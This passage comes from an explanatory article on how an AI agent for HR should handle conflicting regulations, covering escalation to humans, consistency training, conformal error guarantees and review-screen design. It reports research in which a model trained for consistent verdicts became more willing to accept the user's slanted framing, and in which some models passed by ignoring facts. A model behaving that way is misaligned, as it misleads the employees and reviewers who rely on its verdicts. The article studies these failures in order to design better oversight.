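Most of the seven people who compared the old and new texts saw no substantial change in meaning for these revisions. But the top three all turn a duty into a ban, such as a duty to oppose torture into a ban on condoning it. These aren't equivalent, and the difference probably explains much of the revisions' success. A chat about cooking neither opposes torture nor condones it, so readers could disagree about whether it breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. The revision settles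 which cases the rule covers, and Regulation 10.213 needs the same clarification for complaints about termination.

He et al. tested each rule alone, so no two rules could conflict, and they varied the instructions for reading the rule rather than a user's phrasing. They acknowledge that their method rewards agreement among readers, who may agree on a meaning the rule's author didn't intend. A rule can also be bad even when readers agree on what it means, as nearly all would with "No employee may ever file a grievance."

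At the university, two boards would have to approve a change to the regulation. In the meantime, HR could give the agent a guidance note such as "Treat a complaint about how the university handled a termination as a complaint about the termination." The employee's lawyer might dispute that reading, but HR would have chosen it openly, and the agent would no longer have to choose a reading for each employee. Most of the work only has to be done once, and clearer rules help human readers too. But some ambiguity is deliberate, because it lets a rule fit situations its authors didn't foresee.

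### Escalating every conflict

An operator can also skip the confidence score and send a case to a human whenever two rules conflict. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, tested this with a fixed program that could overrule a small Gemma 4 model. Their 600 tasks used eleven short policies, most of them invented or simplified.

| Task (150 cases each) | Accuracy without the program | Accuracy with the program |
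|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Detecting policy conflicts | 40.7% | 100% |

The correct decision in all 150 conflict cases was "needs review", so a program that sent every one of them to a human without reading it would also have scored 100%. The experiment shows that fixed code can enforce an escalation that a model often omits, but it doesn't show whether the program would avoid escalating two rules that only appear to conflict.

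The other rows show the effect of applying such a program too broadly. It changed 401 of the 600 decisions, correcting 181 and making 137 correct ones wrong. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that operators should use fixed rules only where a policy is explicit enough to support them. They studied errors on these tasks while developing the program, so it might do worse on new ones.

Detecting a conflict also requires reading the employee's message. A system like CLASH can search the rulebook for conflicting pairs in advance, so that step doesn't depend on how an employee writes. The software can then add Regulation 10.213 whenever the agent retrieves 10.206, and mark the case as a possible conflict. But something still has to decide whether the case falls under both clauses, and "I want to challenge my dismissal" might seem to involve only one. The safest option is to mark every case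 that involves either clause, but that would include routine questions from permanent staff.

Suppose the software marks 100 cases and only 20 contain a real conflict. The agent would be right on 60% of those 20 and 95% of the other 80. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the costs in units of one escalation are:

- acting on all 100: 20 × 0.40 × 4 + 80 × 0.05 × 4 = 48
- escalating all 100: 100
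- escalating only the 20 real conflicts: 20 + 16 = 36

In this invented example, escalating everything costs about twice as much as escalating nothing. False alarms can also get reviewers used to approving cases without much thought.

HR needs to resolve each conflict only once, though, instead of once per employee. After HR decides how the two regulations fit together, the software can store the ruling and the agent can apply it to the next employee with the same facts. The agent would also repeat a wrong ruling, but HR could find and correct it in one place.

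### Training for consistency

Developers could instead train a model to give steadier verdicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) describes an experiment that shows how this can go wrong. A small Gemma 4 model argued about moral dilemmas from classic novels and then judged pairs of its own arguments in both orders. Training rewarded the arguments it preferred, but a pair counted as a tie if the preference reversed with the order. The reward was for argument quality, so consistency was a by-product.

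| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flip when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect advice to users | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chooses the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but also more willing to accept the user's framing. When a larger model graded the same replies, the increase in accepting the user's framing was 4.3 points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the easiest premise to use, which is the one in the prompt. The evidence comes from one small model, although two variants of the training produced the same pattern.

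Showing the untrained model four chosen examples had a similar effect. Order flips fell to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies.

A model trained this way could pass the eight-version test more often and still be misled by the employee's slanted account. If all the versions contained that account, the model would give the same slanted verdict in every order. The improvement also didn't carry over to judging pairs of human-written arguments, where the model's order flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

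Training might do better if it rewarded the model for reaching the same verdict across different framings as well as different orders. It would also need cases in which a new fact should change the verdict. Otherwise, the model could succeed by ignoring the facts, as some models did in the insurance experiment.

### What a guarantee covers

Whichever design an operator chooses, it needs a threshold, and the operator will want to know how many wrong verdicts that threshold lets through. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. Their models predict which of two texts people will prefer, and a prediction is right if it matches the human choice. The guarantee is

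P(the model agrees with the human | the model decides) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the operator will tolerate. It would suit an HR agent if "correct" means what HR would decide.

The procedure needs a calibration set of cases with recorded human decisions. It starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts the errors among the cases the model would decide and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, typically with 90% certainty. It stops before that limit exceeds α. If α is 10%, a threshold that produces 12 errors in 200 decided cases would pass, because the upper limit is about 9%. One that produces 16 errors would fail, because the limit is about 11%, although the observed rate is 8%. Even if the model makes no errors, the procedure needs at least 22 decided cases, which may be more than an HR department has for any one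 conflict.

The calculation makes a large difference. In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. An ordinary confidence trigger, set at 0.90 on GPT-4's answer probability, reached that target in only 42% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. Jung and colleagues' full system, which tries cheaper models before GPT-4, reached it in 91%, but it decided only 56% of cases, compared with 90% for the ordinary trigger.

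Part of the improvement came from a better confidence score. The researchers ran each case five times with different examples of human decisions in the prompt and averaged the answer probabilities. For GPT-4 on one set of chatbot replies, this cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. When they assigned the example decisions at random, the error still fell to 0.113. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over different prompts, which supports asking the HR agent several versions of the same question.

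The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and live cases come from the same source. Jung and colleagues calibrated on texts from some chatbots and judged texts from others, and the guarantee still held. They didn't test a change in how users phrase a case. If HR staff write the calibration cases in neutral language and employees write the live ones, the assumption fails.

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested that kind of change in October 2026. Their system returns a list of answers that it can't rule out, and the guarantee is that the right answer appears on the list at least 90% of the time. An agent could act when the list contains one verdict and escalate when it contains more. An answer stays on the list if its score is below a cutoff set on calibration questions. In the basic version,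 the score averages the model's doubt about answer y over m paraphrases:

score(y) = (1/m) × Σ_i [1 − P(y | paraphrase i)]

The researchers compared several scores on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with Qwen3-8B as the model. The table shows how often the list contained the right answer.

| Source of the score | Calibration and live questions both reworded | Only live questions reworded |
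|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, one wording | 89.7–91.5% | 88.6–91.4% |
| Model's probabilities, averaged over paraphrases | 89.7–91.1% | 84.8–88.2% |
| Trained classifier, averaged over paraphrases | 89.9–91.5% | 92.1–95.9% |

Averaging the model's own probabilities fell short of the 90% target on all five sets when only the live questions were reworded, but stayed close to it when the calibration questions were reworded in the same way. The classifier did better, but it uses the model's internal state and needs thousands of labelled questions. Xin and colleagues found that most of the gain in precision came from the classifier itself, while averaging made the lists less likely to change when the wording did.

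The proof for reworded live questions requires the paraphrasing program to produce the same range of paraphrases whichever version of a question it starts from. It would hardly do so for an angry two-page letter and a one-line query about the same dismissal. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) similarly limits its calibration to a particular family of prompts, fitted model and population.

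The HR agent should be calibrated on real employee messages that go through exactly the same steps as live ones, including the neutral form. It must be recalibrated whenever the form, the model or the regulations change. Even then, the guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average, so the agent could meet it and still get every case like the dismissed employee's wrong.

### What the human reviewer sees

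Escalation leaves the decision to a person instead of the model, but that person still reads an account of the case, and its wording can influence them too. Jhang cites research in which people's estimates shifted toward numbers they had just seen, and in which people favoured preselected options. He and colleagues describe a study in which people chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them personally, a framing that increased their support for protecting the worst-off.

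A review screen that shows "Agent's verdict: no, 66% confident. Approve?" therefore gives the HR officer both a number to start from and a default answer. If the officer also reads only the agent's summary, any slant in it reaches them uncorrected. The effect could spread, because the officer's decisions become the calibration data for later cases. A procedure like Jung and colleagues' would then certify the agent's agreement with reviewers it had already influenced.

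Bui tested a remedy for models that came from a book by the former poker player Annie Duke, who advises people to write down what they believe before they learn how things turned out. A review screen could apply this advice by first showing an officer the undisputed facts, the disputed ones and both regulations in full, including the paragraph that excludes terminations. The officer would record a provisional decision and only then see the agent's verdict. The employee's own message should also be available, since the neutral form may have left something out. None of these experiments tested such a screen on people who resolve rule conflicts, so an operator would have to try it.

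It would also take longer. If a review takes 20 minutes instead of 15 and correcting an error still takes an hour, the best confidence threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.67. Fewer cases would reach a human, but each would get a more independent decision.

After the provisional decision, the officer should see which change of wording altered the verdict. A message such as "The agent answers yes when it reads 10.213 first" shows which text needs attention, but "66%" gives no such information. If the screen gives a number, a count such as "The agent answered no in six of eight versions" may be easier to understand, because research that Jhang cites found that people handle some probability problems better when the numbers are given as counts. The screen should also explain that this count doesn't mean "no" has a 75% chance of being right.

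*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes recording each decision in a journal, along with its sources, the policy conditions that applied, and any human approval or override. The paper doesn't evaluate the idea, but such a journal would let HR find an earlier ruling on the same two regulations and notice when a new one contradicts it.

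Reviewers may well contradict one another. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each case, people agreed with the majority 90% of the time on cases the model had decided and 82% of the time on cases it had not. The cases that reach HR are likely to be the ones HR officers disagree on too. An operator can occasionally send the same case to two officers, with the regulations in opposite orders, and compare their decisions.
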